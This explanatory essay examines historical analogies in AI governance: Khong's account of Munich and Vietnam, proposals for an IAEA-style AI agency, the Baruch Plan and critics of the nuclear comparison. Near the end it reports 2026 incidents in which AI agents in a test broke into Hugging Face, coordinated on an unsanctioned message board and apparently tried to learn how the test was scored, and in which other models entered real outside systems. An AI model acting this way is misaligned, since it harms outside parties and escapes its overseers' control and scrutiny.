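# Nuclear, Manhattan Project, Asilomar and social media analogies in AI policy

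## What a historical analogy does in a policy decision

A historical analogy is an inference that because a present case resembles a past one in some respects, it will probably resemble it in another. Politicians and generals have long reasoned this way about war, and people who argue about artificial intelligence (AI) now do the same with earlier technologies. Some compare AI to nuclear weapons and want similar treaties and inspectors. Some want an AI project modelled on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Researchers cite the 1975 conference at Asilomar in California, where biologists agreed on limits to their own experiments in genetic engineering. Legislators say they do not intend to repeat the mistake governments made when they mostly left social media alone while it grew.

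A proposal can rely heavily on such a comparison. In 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published a statement on governing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Sophia Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, cites it as a proposal for an oversight body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). IAEA inspectors check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons.

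Anyone who accepts the comparison with the IAEA also accepts that AI is dangerous on something like the scale of nuclear weapons; that national regulators cannot handle the danger alone; that AI has some ingredient inspectors could find and measure, as they can uranium; that rival governments would let the inspectors in; and that the IAEA has worked well enough to be worth copying. These claims may all be true, but the comparison doesn't support any of them. Matthijs Maas makes the same point in *AI is Like…*, a survey of AI metaphors from the Institute for Law & AI. He says that comparisons with the IAEA and with CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, influence what policymakers and the public believe about which AI problems need global governance, whether that takes a new organisation, and whether states could create one.

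### Khong's six tasks

Psychologists call the past event the source case and the present problem the target case. Ghilani, Luminet and Klein (2022), in *When History Seems to Repeat Itself*, describe how a person retrieves a source case from memory, matches its elements to elements of the target, and infers further similarities from the ones already found. To make a prediction, the person reasons that because situation X led to outcome Y, and today's situation resembles X, today's situation will lead to something like Y. Nobody can check whether the outcomes match until today's outcome happens. The prediction is only as reliable as the assumption that the same causes operate in both cases.

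Yuen Foong Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992) is the standard account of how leaders use such inferences. Khong, a political scientist, studied the American decisions of 1965 to fight in Vietnam and identified six ways analogies help decision-makers. They help define the situation, assess the stakes and suggest a remedy. They then help evaluate each option by predicting its chances of success, judging its morality and warning of its dangers.

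One of his cases is Munich, where the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, met Adolf Hitler in 1938 and accepted his demand for the Sudetenland, part of Czechoslovakia. War came the next year anyway, and a generation of American leaders concluded that appeasing a dictator only brings on a worse war. President Harry Truman drew that lesson in public in July 1950, when he asked Congress to send troops to Korea. Fifteen years later, President Lyndon Johnson was still using it. *Beware of Munich* (Khong, 2021) quotes a note he scribbled to himself while deciding about Vietnam: "To give in = another Munich. If not here—then Thailand." The note covers several of the tasks at once. In full, the analogy ran roughly as follows.

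| Task | What Munich supplied in the Vietnam deliberations |
|---|---|
| Define the situation | An aggressor is making the first of a series of demands |
| Assess the stakes | World peace, and the worth of American promises to allies |
| Suggest a remedy | A strong military response, and an early one |
| Predict an option's chances | Firmness will work, because it would have stopped Hitler |
| Judge an option's morality | To give way is to abandon a small country, as Britain abandoned the Czechs |
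| Warn of an option's dangers | To give way now means a worse war later, perhaps in Thailand |

The entry on chances of success is a guess, because nobody knows whether a more resolute Britain would have stopped Hitler. Khong thinks this gap is part of Munich's appeal, since it lets the person using the analogy supply the outcome. The warning is also one-sided, because it covers the dangers of giving way but not those of a long land war in Asia.

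The tasks also require different degrees of similarity. A precedent can convey that the stakes are very high as long as the two dangers are comparable in size. Predicting that a remedy will work also requires the causes to match, which is a much stricter condition.

### Surface and structural similarity

Two cases have surface similarity when they share visible features, such as a race between great powers or worried famous scientists. They have structural similarity when they share the causes that made a remedy succeed or fail in the earlier case.

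In the debate over the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme, commentators used two precedents from interwar German history. Advocates of a hard line could cite Munich, while those who favoured leniency could cite the Versailles Treaty of 1919, whose harsh terms for Germany, on a common reading, helped to bring about the next war. On the surface Iran fitted both, with a government that its opponents distrusted, negotiations among great powers, a signed agreement and the possibility of war afterwards. This surface likeness cannot settle which precedent to follow, because the two support opposite policies.

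On the usual account, concession failed at Munich because Hitler wanted far more than he was asking for and each success encouraged him to demand more. Harshness failed at Versailles because it left a defeated country with a grievance that a demagogue could use. These causes can help policymakers work out what to ask about Iran, but only evidence about Iran could show whether its leaders would accept concessions and keep pursuing a bomb, or whether pressure would push them towards one.

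People are not good at this kind of matching unaided. Psychologists who study analogy have found that people tend to recall past cases that share surface features with the present one. Familiarity also matters. *Parallels, prescience and the past* (Mumford, 2015) reviews work by the political scientist Robert Jervis, who found that politicians favour events they lived through, events that marked their generation, and the last war their country fought.

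Something similar may have happened with AI. Su and Jia (2025), in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* (roughly, "Getting Past the Nuclear Analogy Trap"), observe that several scholars of AI and international security had previously spent years on nuclear questions, so the comparison came naturally to them. Su and Jia also explain why it misleads. Analysts pair AI with nuclear technology because each seems to far surpass the other technologies of its day, but that similarity gives little reason to expect the two to behave alike.

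Su and Jia argue that nuclear technology and AI differ in structure. Nuclear technology came out of secret, tightly controlled laboratories and has a limited set of uses. Regulators know what the danger is, even if they do not know who has the material. AI has grown largely through open research, and its value depends on where people apply it. Both regulators and developers may be unable to foresee what harms it will cause or where. Su and Jia call this "common ignorance", and they doubt that a system for guarding a known danger can manage it. Their argument is persuasive about AI in general, but it has less force against proposals that concern only a handful of the most powerful systems, whose developers do work in secret.

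Differences between two cases weaken an analogy only if they affect the causes of the outcome. Some differences are unavoidable, because two cases that matched in every respect would be the same case. USIP's *The Perils of a Cold War Analogy for Today's U.S.-China Rivalry* quotes the historian David Hackett Fischer's remark that a "perfect analogy" is a contradiction in terms.

Ghilani and colleagues tried to measure how much an analogy influences the people who hear it. They used the Iranian example, first with 132 students, most of them Belgian, and then with 392 British adults. Each participant read that either harshness at Versailles or appeasement at Munich had helped to cause the Second World War, and then read a mock newspaper article that described the American stance towards Iran as either uncompromising or conciliatory. Participants then estimated how Iran would behave over the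 next five years, and the researchers turned the estimates into a score from −100 (Iran will build weapons) to 100 (Iran will keep to civilian energy).

Among the students who had read about Versailles, the average score was about 20 points lower when the Americans were uncompromising than when they were conciliatory. Among those who had read about Munich, it was nearly 4 points higher. These results suggested that the lessons had an effect. In the larger British sample, though, an uncompromising stance went with a score 6 to 7 points lower whichever lesson people had read, and the difference between the two lessons almost disappeared. Across all four of the team's experiments, including two on other political events, the average effect was tiny, at 0.08 standard deviations. It rose to 0.24 among people who knew less than most about the current situation. Giving members of the public a short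 text to read provides weak evidence about presidents, who live with their analogies for years. But the larger effect among less informed people is relevant to AI, which is new to nearly everybody.

### Guidance or justification

Sceptics think this account takes analogies too seriously. In their view, leaders decide on other grounds and then pick a precedent that the public will recognise. Leaders can find one for almost any policy, as the pairing of Munich with Versailles suggests. They may do this in good faith, because people most readily remember the cases that suit them.

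Mumford offers much support for this. He argues that since the attacks of 11 September 2001 analogies have increasingly served to justify policies that ideology had already recommended. He finds this on both sides of the Iraq war debate, where supporters likened Saddam Hussein to Hitler and opponents likened the war to Vietnam. He grants that the practice is older. During the Suez crisis of 1956, the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, sought American support for military action by writing to President Eisenhower that Egypt's seizure of the canal resembled Hitler's opening moves in the 1930s. Mumford reads the letter as an attempt to justify a bad war by associating it with a good one.

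Khong replies that leaders use analogies to think as well as to justify policies. His evidence comes from private settings. American officials raised the lessons of the 1930s in internal deliberations over both Korea and Vietnam, where they had no voters to win over, and Johnson was the only reader of his note. Some of Mumford's own material also supports Khong's view. On the day after the September 2001 attacks, President George W. Bush met his National Security Council and was frustrated that everyone there was thinking about the Gulf War of 1991. He considered that the wrong analogy and was thinking about Vietnam instead.

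*Another Munich crisis?*, an essay in the Australian policy journal The Strategist, argues that the scientific method is of little use in foreign policy and that in a crisis leaders have only history to inform their decisions. It still treats reasoning by analogy as intrinsically flawed.

People sometimes use an analogy to choose a policy and sometimes to defend one chosen on other grounds, which is called justificatory use. The practical problem is telling the two apart in a given case. An analogy that guided a choice should have left traces that a justification would not, and there are four tests for such traces.

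1. Did the speaker use the analogy in private before the choice? Johnson's note counts for a lot here and Eden's letter for little, since Eden was writing to win somebody over. Private use is not proof, because officials also sell policies to one another behind closed doors.

2. Does the chosen policy follow from the analogy? In 2001 Bush took from Vietnam a fear of losing the public's trust, his secretary of state, Colin Powell, took a fear of fighting without a strategic plan, and his defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, took a dislike of pauses in the bombing. A precedent that loose cannot have picked one option out of several by itself.

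3. Does the speaker accept the analogy's unwelcome implications? The lesson of Munich is that Britain should have stood firm even at the price of war in 1938. A politician who cites Munich and promises that firmness will be cheap has kept only the convenient half. Likewise, an AI company that compares its product to a nuclear weapon ought to expect governments to license and inspect its laboratories.

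4. Does the speaker keep to the analogy when the remedy becomes costly? It is easy to hold to a precedent that asks nothing. The test bites when the remedy starts to cost money, votes, market share or lives.

Johnson does rather well on these tests, but they can show only that an analogy guided a decision, not that the guidance was good. His old friend Senator Mike Mansfield repeatedly told him that Vietnam was not another Munich, and Johnson went to war anyway. The war killed more than 50,000 American soldiers and, by Khong's figure, millions of Vietnamese. Khong reports that specialists have found that historical analogies generally mislead policymakers, because attention to the similarities hides the differences. This concern goes back at least to 1986, when Richard Neustadt and Ernest May of Harvard wrote *Thinking in Time* in response to what War on the Rocks describes as haphazard uses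 of history that had contributed to policy debacles at home and abroad.

### The supply of AI analogies

Maas collected 55 analogies for AI and sorted them by theme: what AI is (a brain, an alien, a trick), how it works (an evolutionary process, "autocomplete on steroids"), how people relate to it (a tool, an animal, a slave), how people use it (an adviser, a weapon, the new electricity) and what side effects it has (a pollutant, a driver of catastrophe). Nuclear weapons appear as one example of a critical strategic asset. A person who compares AI to nuclear weapons is therefore choosing one analogy among many, even if they don't realize it.

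The choice of analogy has effects well before a law reaches a vote. Maas distinguishes five stages at which a metaphor can matter: which technologies people build, how scholars study the effects, which effects reach the political agenda, how policymakers frame the problem, and how legislatures and courts respond. If officials regard AI systems as products, for instance, product-safety law seems the obvious way to regulate them, but it doesn't address risks that arise while a company is still developing a system. In court, disputes over analogies can be explicit. Artists who sued the makers of image generators called the models sophisticated collage tools that store compressed copies of their work. The reply compared a model to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture, which would make the training either fair use or outside the scope of copyright law.

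Maas is careful about the size of these effects. He cites a 2011 study in which people who read about crime as a "beast" leaned towards law-and-order policies, while those who read about it as a "virus" gave more weight to public-health measures. A majority still preferred law and order under both descriptions. That fits the small effects in the Iranian experiments.

He also holds that a metaphor cannot strictly be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. That seems fair for a loose image such as "AI is an alien", which nobody can refute. But anyone who uses a historical analogy to recommend a remedy is making a prediction, and the prediction can be wrong, as it was when policymakers applied the lesson of Munich to Vietnam.

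Maas's list even includes a metaphor from the ordinary vocabulary of AI policy, the word "frontier" in "frontier AI", which means the most capable general AI models at a given time. The definition Hatz uses also includes a judgement about danger, since it covers models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety.

### The nuclear comparison in research

Hatz asks what researchers gain from comparing AI with nuclear technology. She searched two citation databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language work that aims to inform AI governance and explicitly draws on nuclear technology, its history, its institutions or Cold War strategic ideas. She also checked reference lists, and ended up with 43 articles and reports.

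Nuclear analogies in AI policy address four problem areas. Some concern the early years of a transformative technology, when scientists expected the bomb but nobody had yet worked out how to control it. Others concern security and strategy between rival states. Researchers use a large group to look for models of international institutions and agreements, above all the IAEA. The newest group concerns domestic safety regulation, where researchers draw on nuclear power stations rather than bombs, and often on aviation.

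The most common objection to all this work is that the two technologies are too different. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware, while AI is a general-purpose technology used across the whole economy, like electricity or computing. The benefits of such technologies come from their spread and often arrive slowly. Su and Jia cite research that found electrification took half a century to have a real effect on productivity. Stopping AI from spreading could therefore cost the world economy a great deal, unlike stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, which costs it very little.

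Critics add that AI is software, which an inspector cannot weigh or count. Many researchers respond by pointing to compute, the chips and processing power used to train and run AI models. Unlike data and algorithms, advanced chips are physical objects, and they come from a concentrated supply chain, so several works in Hatz's review treat them as the counterpart of enriched uranium. Proponents of the comparison acknowledge that chips are not radioactive and are harder to detect, and that once a developer releases a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone who has them can copy and run the model.

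Hatz does not dispute the differences, but she argues that the critics have mistaken the purpose of the analogy. They assume that researchers want to copy a policy from one field to the other, which would require a close likeness. She finds that researchers mostly use nuclear history in three other ways: as a source of concepts, as a source of cautions, and to make bolder options possible to discuss.

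This is a good defence of the research, though it is stronger for some of the three uses than for others, and strongest for bold options. In the 1940s serious people proposed that states hand dangerous nuclear work to an international authority, and governments listened for a while. That shows governments can take such an idea seriously, no matter how little AI resembles uranium.

Concepts are also easy to borrow, but they carry assumptions from their original setting. Strategists have turned Mutual Assured Destruction into Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the idea that rivals deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. The term lets them describe a standoff precisely, but it can also lead readers to assume that a stable standoff is possible. Maas worries about analogies bringing in tacit assumptions of this kind.

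Only some cautionary analogies require the two cases to be structurally similar. Researchers who conclude that nuclear-style inspection would fail for software are identifying a difference between the cases, so they don't need a close likeness. A warning drawn from a past failure needs structural similarity as much as a lesson from success does. For example, Hatz reports the view that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, because it saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. That failure is a warning about AI only if a rival today would reject a similar plan for a similar reason.

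The selection of works also skews the result. Hatz left out writing that discusses the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case or theory, and writing that makes no recommendation for AI. Both rules are sensible in a review of lessons learned, but they mean that most of the 43 works come from people who already thought the comparison worth pursuing. The rules could easily have excluded a critic who argued only that the comparison misleads. Because the search was in English, it would also have missed work such as Su and Jia's.

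Within those limits, the review finds that earlier works tended to focus on the discovery of fission and the first attempts at control in the 1940s, while more recent ones focus on the inspectors and arms treaties of later decades. Hatz suspects that progress in AI caused this change, and that the most relevant precedent may now change faster than researchers can study it.

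## Nuclear oversight bodies as a model for international control of AI

The case for an IAEA for AI combines a claim about how dangerous AI could become with a claim about what governments should do. Both claims reached a wide audience in May 2023.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released a one-sentence statement that called for making reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". According to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No leader of Meta had signed.

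The sentence in the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* gives no probability, describes no way in which AI might kill everyone, and recommends no policy. The organisers explain on the statement's web page that they wanted to make severe risks easier to discuss and to show how many experts take them seriously. The comparison with nuclear war indicates the scale of the risk and only has to be roughly right. The headline of the press release was stronger, since it put the risk "on scale with nuclear war". Someone who thought extinction very unlikely could sign the sentence, because even a small chance of extinction would deserve attention, but might not have agreed with the headline.

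In the press release, Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, also proposed a remedy, saying that the world had "successfully cooperated to mitigate risks related to nuclear war" and that AI needed the same level of effort. He may be right, but only if cooperation, rather than luck or the fear of retaliation, is a large part of the reason nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and if whatever made that cooperation possible also exists for AI.

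Eight days earlier, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had proposed a much more definite remedy in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for any project above a threshold of capability or of resources such as compute. The agency could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards, and restrict how widely developers deployed a system. Companies would begin by adopting some of the requirements voluntarily, and individual countries would follow. The agency would concentrate on existential risk and leave questions such as what an AI may say to each country.

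The three authors wanted no licences or audits for models well below the threshold, and they considered the risks of 2023's systems comparable to those of other internet technologies. The nuclear comparison therefore applied to the systems OpenAI hoped to build, not the ones it was selling. This position is coherent, but OpenAI had to give up very little to hold it at the time, so it is weak evidence of how far the company would follow the analogy once that required real sacrifices.

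The idea spread quickly. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich recalls in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that Altman cited the IAEA as a precedent before the US Senate the same month. Klyman and Piliero (2024) report in *AI and the A-bomb* that he has also suggested an AI version of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American nuclear power stations. Unlike the IAEA, the commission licenses companies and can refuse them a licence.

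On 12 June 2023, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said he would be "favorable to the idea" of an AI agency inspired by the IAEA. The New Arab's *UN chief Guterres backs idea of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency* presents this as support for a proposal by AI executives. China Daily's *UN chief supports creation of AI watchdog body* (2023) gives a fuller version of his remarks, in which he also announced a high-level advisory body on AI. The United Nations' *António Guterres (UN Secretary-General) on launching the Secretary-General's Advisory Body* records its later launch. He could appoint advisers himself, but only governments could create an agency with inspectors.

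Two years later, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also called for an international institution to govern AI, with the IAEA as a guide. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, write that he was answering an interviewer who asked whether he worried about ending up like J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the design of the atomic bomb and later regretted what followed. Hassabis did not explicitly accept the comparison.

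### What the IAEA does

Governments founded the IAEA in 1957. It has more than 170 member countries, according to Quartz, and it both promotes and inspects peaceful nuclear energy. Its checks are most thorough in countries that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 as states without nuclear weapons.

A state first declares to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) what nuclear material it has and where, and provides the design of each plant. For AI, governments would have to make developers report large training runs and the data centres that could host them, and would first have to decide what counts as large. Physics largely determines what counts as a significant amount of nuclear material. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and better software will not greatly reduce that amount. A compute threshold for AI would go out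 of date as better algorithms get more capability out of the same chips. A capability threshold would avoid that problem, but developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it.

Operators record every receipt, shipment and loss of material, and the agency's inspectors then compare these records with their own measurements. This works because a kilogram of plutonium that has left one building must be somewhere else. The same is true of chips, so inspectors could count them and perhaps log the hours they run. But a thief can copy model weights and leave the original in place, so this kind of accounting would not detect the theft.

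Inspectors also visit in person, take samples, and leave seals and cameras to cover the time between visits. They mainly check whether the material is where the state says it is and is being used as declared. OpenAI's agency would have to determine whether a system met safety standards, which requires tests that people can trust. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier AI, thinks current safety methods have "significant limitations" and sees no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Even with access to every laboratory, inspectors could not certify that such a system was safe.

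Access is also difficult because inspection exposes secrets. Hatz describes a study by Ding (2024) of American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety, which found that sharing the more complex safety technologies took close technical work and a great deal of trust, since each side risked revealing something sensitive. Baker (2023), whom Hatz also reviews, is more hopeful. After studying the successes and failures of nuclear verification (checking that parties keep an agreement), Baker argues that verifying AI agreements could become about as manageable as the problems inspectors have already handled, if verification concentrates on physical inputs such as chips and someone develops the methods in advance.

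Inspecting declared sites is easier than finding secret ones. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors learned that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme alongside the plants it had declared. The IAEA responded with a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors wider access, though states may decline to sign it. An AI agency would face the same problem with undeclared data centres. Tracking energy use as well as compute, as OpenAI has suggested, would help, because a very large data centre needs a lot of electricity.

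As a last step, the IAEA's board, which consists of member states, can refer a country to the UN Security Council if it concludes that the country has broken its obligations. The agency itself can do little more than withdraw its help and suspend the country's membership rights. A similar referral process for AI would be weakest against China and the United States, which lead the world in AI and each have a veto on the Council.

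Even inspection depends on the cooperation of the inspected state. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, told its general conference in September 2026 that the agency had withdrawn its inspectors from Iran. Apart from one visit to the Bushehr power station in June, it had verified nothing on the ground there for more than six months, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *UAEA Başkanı Grossi, küresel nükleer silahlanmaya karşı uyarıda bulundu*. The wider treaty system is also weak. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 with no successor, and that the year's conference to review the NPT ended without an agreed document. The IAEA did useful work for decades in countries that let it in, so these failures do not make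 it a bad model, but they suggest that an AI agency would be only as strong as the major powers' support for it.

A larger but less discussed mismatch is that the IAEA has never policed the American or Russian arsenals, because the NPT recognises five nuclear powers and doesn't oblige them to open their weapons programmes. An AI agency that faithfully copied the IAEA would inspect everyone except the leading laboratories. OpenAI proposed nearly the reverse, an agency that would focus mainly on the most advanced projects. Governments once discussed a nuclear plan of that kind but failed to agree on it.

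### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946 the US government published a plan from two groups. One was a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official. The other was a panel of advisers, including Oppenheimer, under David Lilienthal, who ran a public power authority in Tennessee. The two groups considered banning atomic weapons and using inspectors to enforce the ban, but concluded that inspection alone would not make anyone safe. If every country could run its own uranium plants, the inspectors would have to work out what each government privately meant to do with them.

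Supporters of an IAEA for AI seldom mention that the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946, the first serious official study of nuclear control, rejected a system that relied only on inspectors. The report proposed instead that an international authority control the raw materials and do all the dangerous work itself. A government that ran its own dangerous plant would be in breach, whatever it said the plant was for. One passage in OpenAI's text loosely resembles this plan, suggesting that governments might set up a joint project and that many existing AI efforts could become part of it.

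President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations that June, and Baruch made it stricter. Violators would face punishment that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only after the control system was working. The Soviet Union replied that governments should ban and destroy the weapons first.

Each side asked the other to take the early risk. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its own atomic work while the Americans still had bombs. The Soviet plan required the Americans to disarm before anybody could check what the Soviet Union was doing. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further without Soviet consent, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

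Researchers have drawn different lessons from this for AI, and Hatz summarises two of them. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) attribute the failure to growing Cold War tensions, worries about sovereignty, too much secrecy, and political manoeuvring inside the United States. They are also struck that, between 1944 and 1951, great powers seriously discussed avoiding an arms race and influential people considered giving up a monopoly on the most powerful weapon in the world. They conclude that a sudden technological change can briefly make extreme proposals respectable, and warn that secrecy can damage a government's deliberations and the trust that cooperation needs.

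Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation RAND, emphasise one cause of the Baruch Plan's failure, the Soviet suspicion that it would cement American dominance. They infer that a country leading in AI should not expect its rivals to accept an agreement that locks in its lead. They contrast the plan with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which in their view became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb.

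The two readings give different advice about timing. If Zaidi and Dafoe are right, governments should have an ambitious plan ready and act while alarm is fresh. If Boudreaux and colleagues are right, a plan that arrives while one country is ahead will probably fail, however well drafted. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that this is a single case, so nobody can test whether less secrecy would have changed the outcome in 1946. Still, the Soviet Union was already working on its own bomb, with help from spies inside the Manhattan Project. It had a strong reason to refuse any plan that stopped its work first, which favours Boudreaux and colleagues' reading.

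Some early agreements might still work. OpenAI also suggested limiting how fast frontier capability could grow each year. That would slow the leader while allowing others to catch up, so a rival might find it easier to accept than a rule against new entrants. The rival would still have to believe that the leader was obeying the limit.

### The objections and the replies

Horowitz and Kahn object to the nuclear model partly for the common reason that AI is a general-purpose technology and nuclear weapons are not. They also describe the nuclear system as essentially an export cartel, whose members supply material to countries that want energy and withhold it from countries that want weapons. A cartel works only if outsiders can't get the goods elsewhere, which is true of plutonium and enriched uranium. Horowitz and Kahn doubt it will be true of chips, because they expect smuggling, competition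 and better algorithms to weaken any control over them.

They also argue that AI has no threshold like the one between having a bomb and not having one. Even a crude bomb changes how other countries treat its owner, whereas the value of an AI system rises gradually with its performance. Nuclear inspectors therefore know which event they are trying to prevent, but AI inspectors might not.

Horowitz and Kahn concede that superintelligence could be an exception, if the country or company that built it first gained a lasting advantage. But OpenAI's proposal was about superintelligence. Horowitz and Kahn's argument is strong against nuclear-style rules for AI in general and considerably weaker against an agency for a few extreme projects. In June 2025 they answered that superintelligence is an ambiguous and unproven idea, and that less advanced AI has strategic value anyway. By the end of 2026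 the British government thought self-improving AI was close enough to require an international agreement, so the exception is now harder to set aside.

They recommend standards and existing institutions, such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization, instead of an IAEA for AI, and they complain that work on a nuclear-style agency takes effort away from these. Diplomatic time is scarce, so this is a fair point, but it doesn't show that the two approaches conflict. Product standards for ordinary AI could exist alongside an agency for the most powerful systems.

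Klyman and Piliero accept more of the comparison. They agree that bombs and advanced models both need scarce physical inputs, and that the United States and China, which control more than two-thirds of the world's compute for AI, could set rules for it. Their main objection is that peaceful and dangerous uses of AI can't be separated the way nuclear ones can. A country can run a power station without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from spent fuel, so an agreement can allow power stations and forbid those two activities. But an AI system that helps chemists design drugs might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. Control of AI is also more scattered, since by their count companies built 51 notable models in 2023 and governments built two.

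Klyman and Piliero would rather restrain behaviour than technology. One of their models is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which the American and Soviet navies limited dangerous manoeuvres near each other's ships and gave notice of them. They suggest that governments could similarly notify each other of dangerous AI incidents or of the start of large training runs. Another model is the Outer Space Treaty, which makes a country responsible for what its companies do in space. These agreements need much less inspection than the IAEA does. They also leave states free to build the technology, so they would not reassure people who think the danger lies in building it.

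Röhrlich disputes the history behind the argument about boundaries, writing that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons centered on disagreement over where the line lay between peaceful and dangerous use. Diplomats, lawyers and engineers had to negotiate that line, and governments adopted the safeguards they could agree on rather than the most reliable ones. So the absence of an obvious line for AI today does not prove that nobody can draw one. But nuclear negotiators could measure things such as how far a country had enriched its uranium, and AI has no measure as good as that yet.

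*Today's AI Threat*, an essay from CISAC, Stanford's centre for international security, also criticises the 2023 extinction statement and similar attempts to equate AI with the sudden effects of a nuclear attack. It instead compares AI to nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and set off a chain of failures around the world. On this view, AI does harm by disrupting many systems at once, through disinformation, polarisation and synthetic media that people cannot tell from real media. The essay also warns that all-or-nothing thinking drove some of the most dangerous behaviour of the nuclear arms race.

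This criticism applies better to the headline than to the statement, which mentions pandemics as well as nuclear war and does not say how extinction would come about. But it does affect the choice of remedy. An agency that watches a few huge training runs is suited to preventing the loss of control of one very capable system. It would not address harm that comes slowly from millions of uses of ordinary models, which could be the main danger or could exist alongside the first.

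Hatz's reply to the critics is that researchers seldom try to copy a nuclear policy, and the writing on the IAEA fits this. Most of the works she reviews that discuss the agency also stress its limits, and several propose combining some of its functions with parts of other bodies, such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research but does not carry out inspections. Her reply applies less well to Altman, Guterres and Hassabis, because they were recommending an institution to governments, and that recommendation makes sense only if the institution is likely to work.

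Her point that nuclear history makes bold ideas discussable applies to them, and some writers have since proposed going further than the IAEA. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes one international project with a monopoly on developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Its preferred model is Intelsat, the organisation through which governments jointly ran communications satellites from the 1960s. Partners in a joint enterprise share the benefits, which could make it look less like an attempt to keep them behind. The proposal would also restrain the leading country to keep it from sliding into dictatorship. That country would have to accept the restraint while it was ahead, as the United States would have had to in 1946.

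### Whether control needs a Hiroshima

Many sceptics think governments will not accept strong controls on AI because nothing has frightened them enough. Klyman and Piliero describe nuclear governance as a response to the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and one difference they list is that AI has not yet caused mass deaths. Several works in Hatz's review similarly contrast a world united by the bombings with one that still disagrees about AI.

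The dates fit this story badly. The Baruch Plan was proposed within a year of the bombings, while memories were fresh, and it failed. The IAEA was not founded until twelve years after the bombings. In *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, McNamara (2024) estimates that it took about 25 years to negotiate and set up a workable global framework against the spread of nuclear weapons. In the meantime, the superpowers built thousands of warheads. Some of the boldest thinking also came before the bombings, as when the physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to pursue international control before anybody had tested a bomb.

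Röhrlich, who has written a history of the IAEA, calls it "too simple" to think that the shock of the bombings convinced world leaders to stop proliferation. Several people who shaped the early nuclear order believed they could not prevent the bomb from spreading. President Eisenhower proposed the agency in 1953 to share civilian technology and limit weapons. He also wanted to make nuclear development respectable despite its risks, draw attention away from the military atom, and shape the post-war order. Other countries could hope to gain reactors and expertise from it. An AI agency that offered only inspections would lack that attraction.

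So a catastrophe did not by itself produce control. It may still have been necessary, because Hiroshima gave everybody the same vivid idea of what the weapons could do, but nobody can know what would have happened in 1946 without it. A weaker version of the sceptics' argument is therefore still plausible. Shared alarm probably helps, but it can fade or turn into a race long before anyone has built an institution.

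AI had its own alarming event in July 2026, when OpenAI agents (AI models that carry out tasks on their own) taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. In August, the independent evaluator METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot". In September, Anthropic described in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* four cases in which its own models had entered real outside systems during tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them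 to the internet.

These break-ins bear directly on the fear behind the 2023 statement because they show AI systems doing serious things that nobody had asked for. But they are far less alarming than Hiroshima was. They killed nobody and left no ruins to photograph, and a person needs some knowledge of computing to see why they matter. Unlike Hiroshima, they can also be seen as laboratory accidents, which would mean that companies ran dangerous tests carelessly and should build better enclosures.

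### What governments did next

The most direct responses relied on existing law. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable, as the Los Angeles Times reported. In early December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Both moves treat the break-ins as possible failures by particular companies, and neither would create an international inspectorate.

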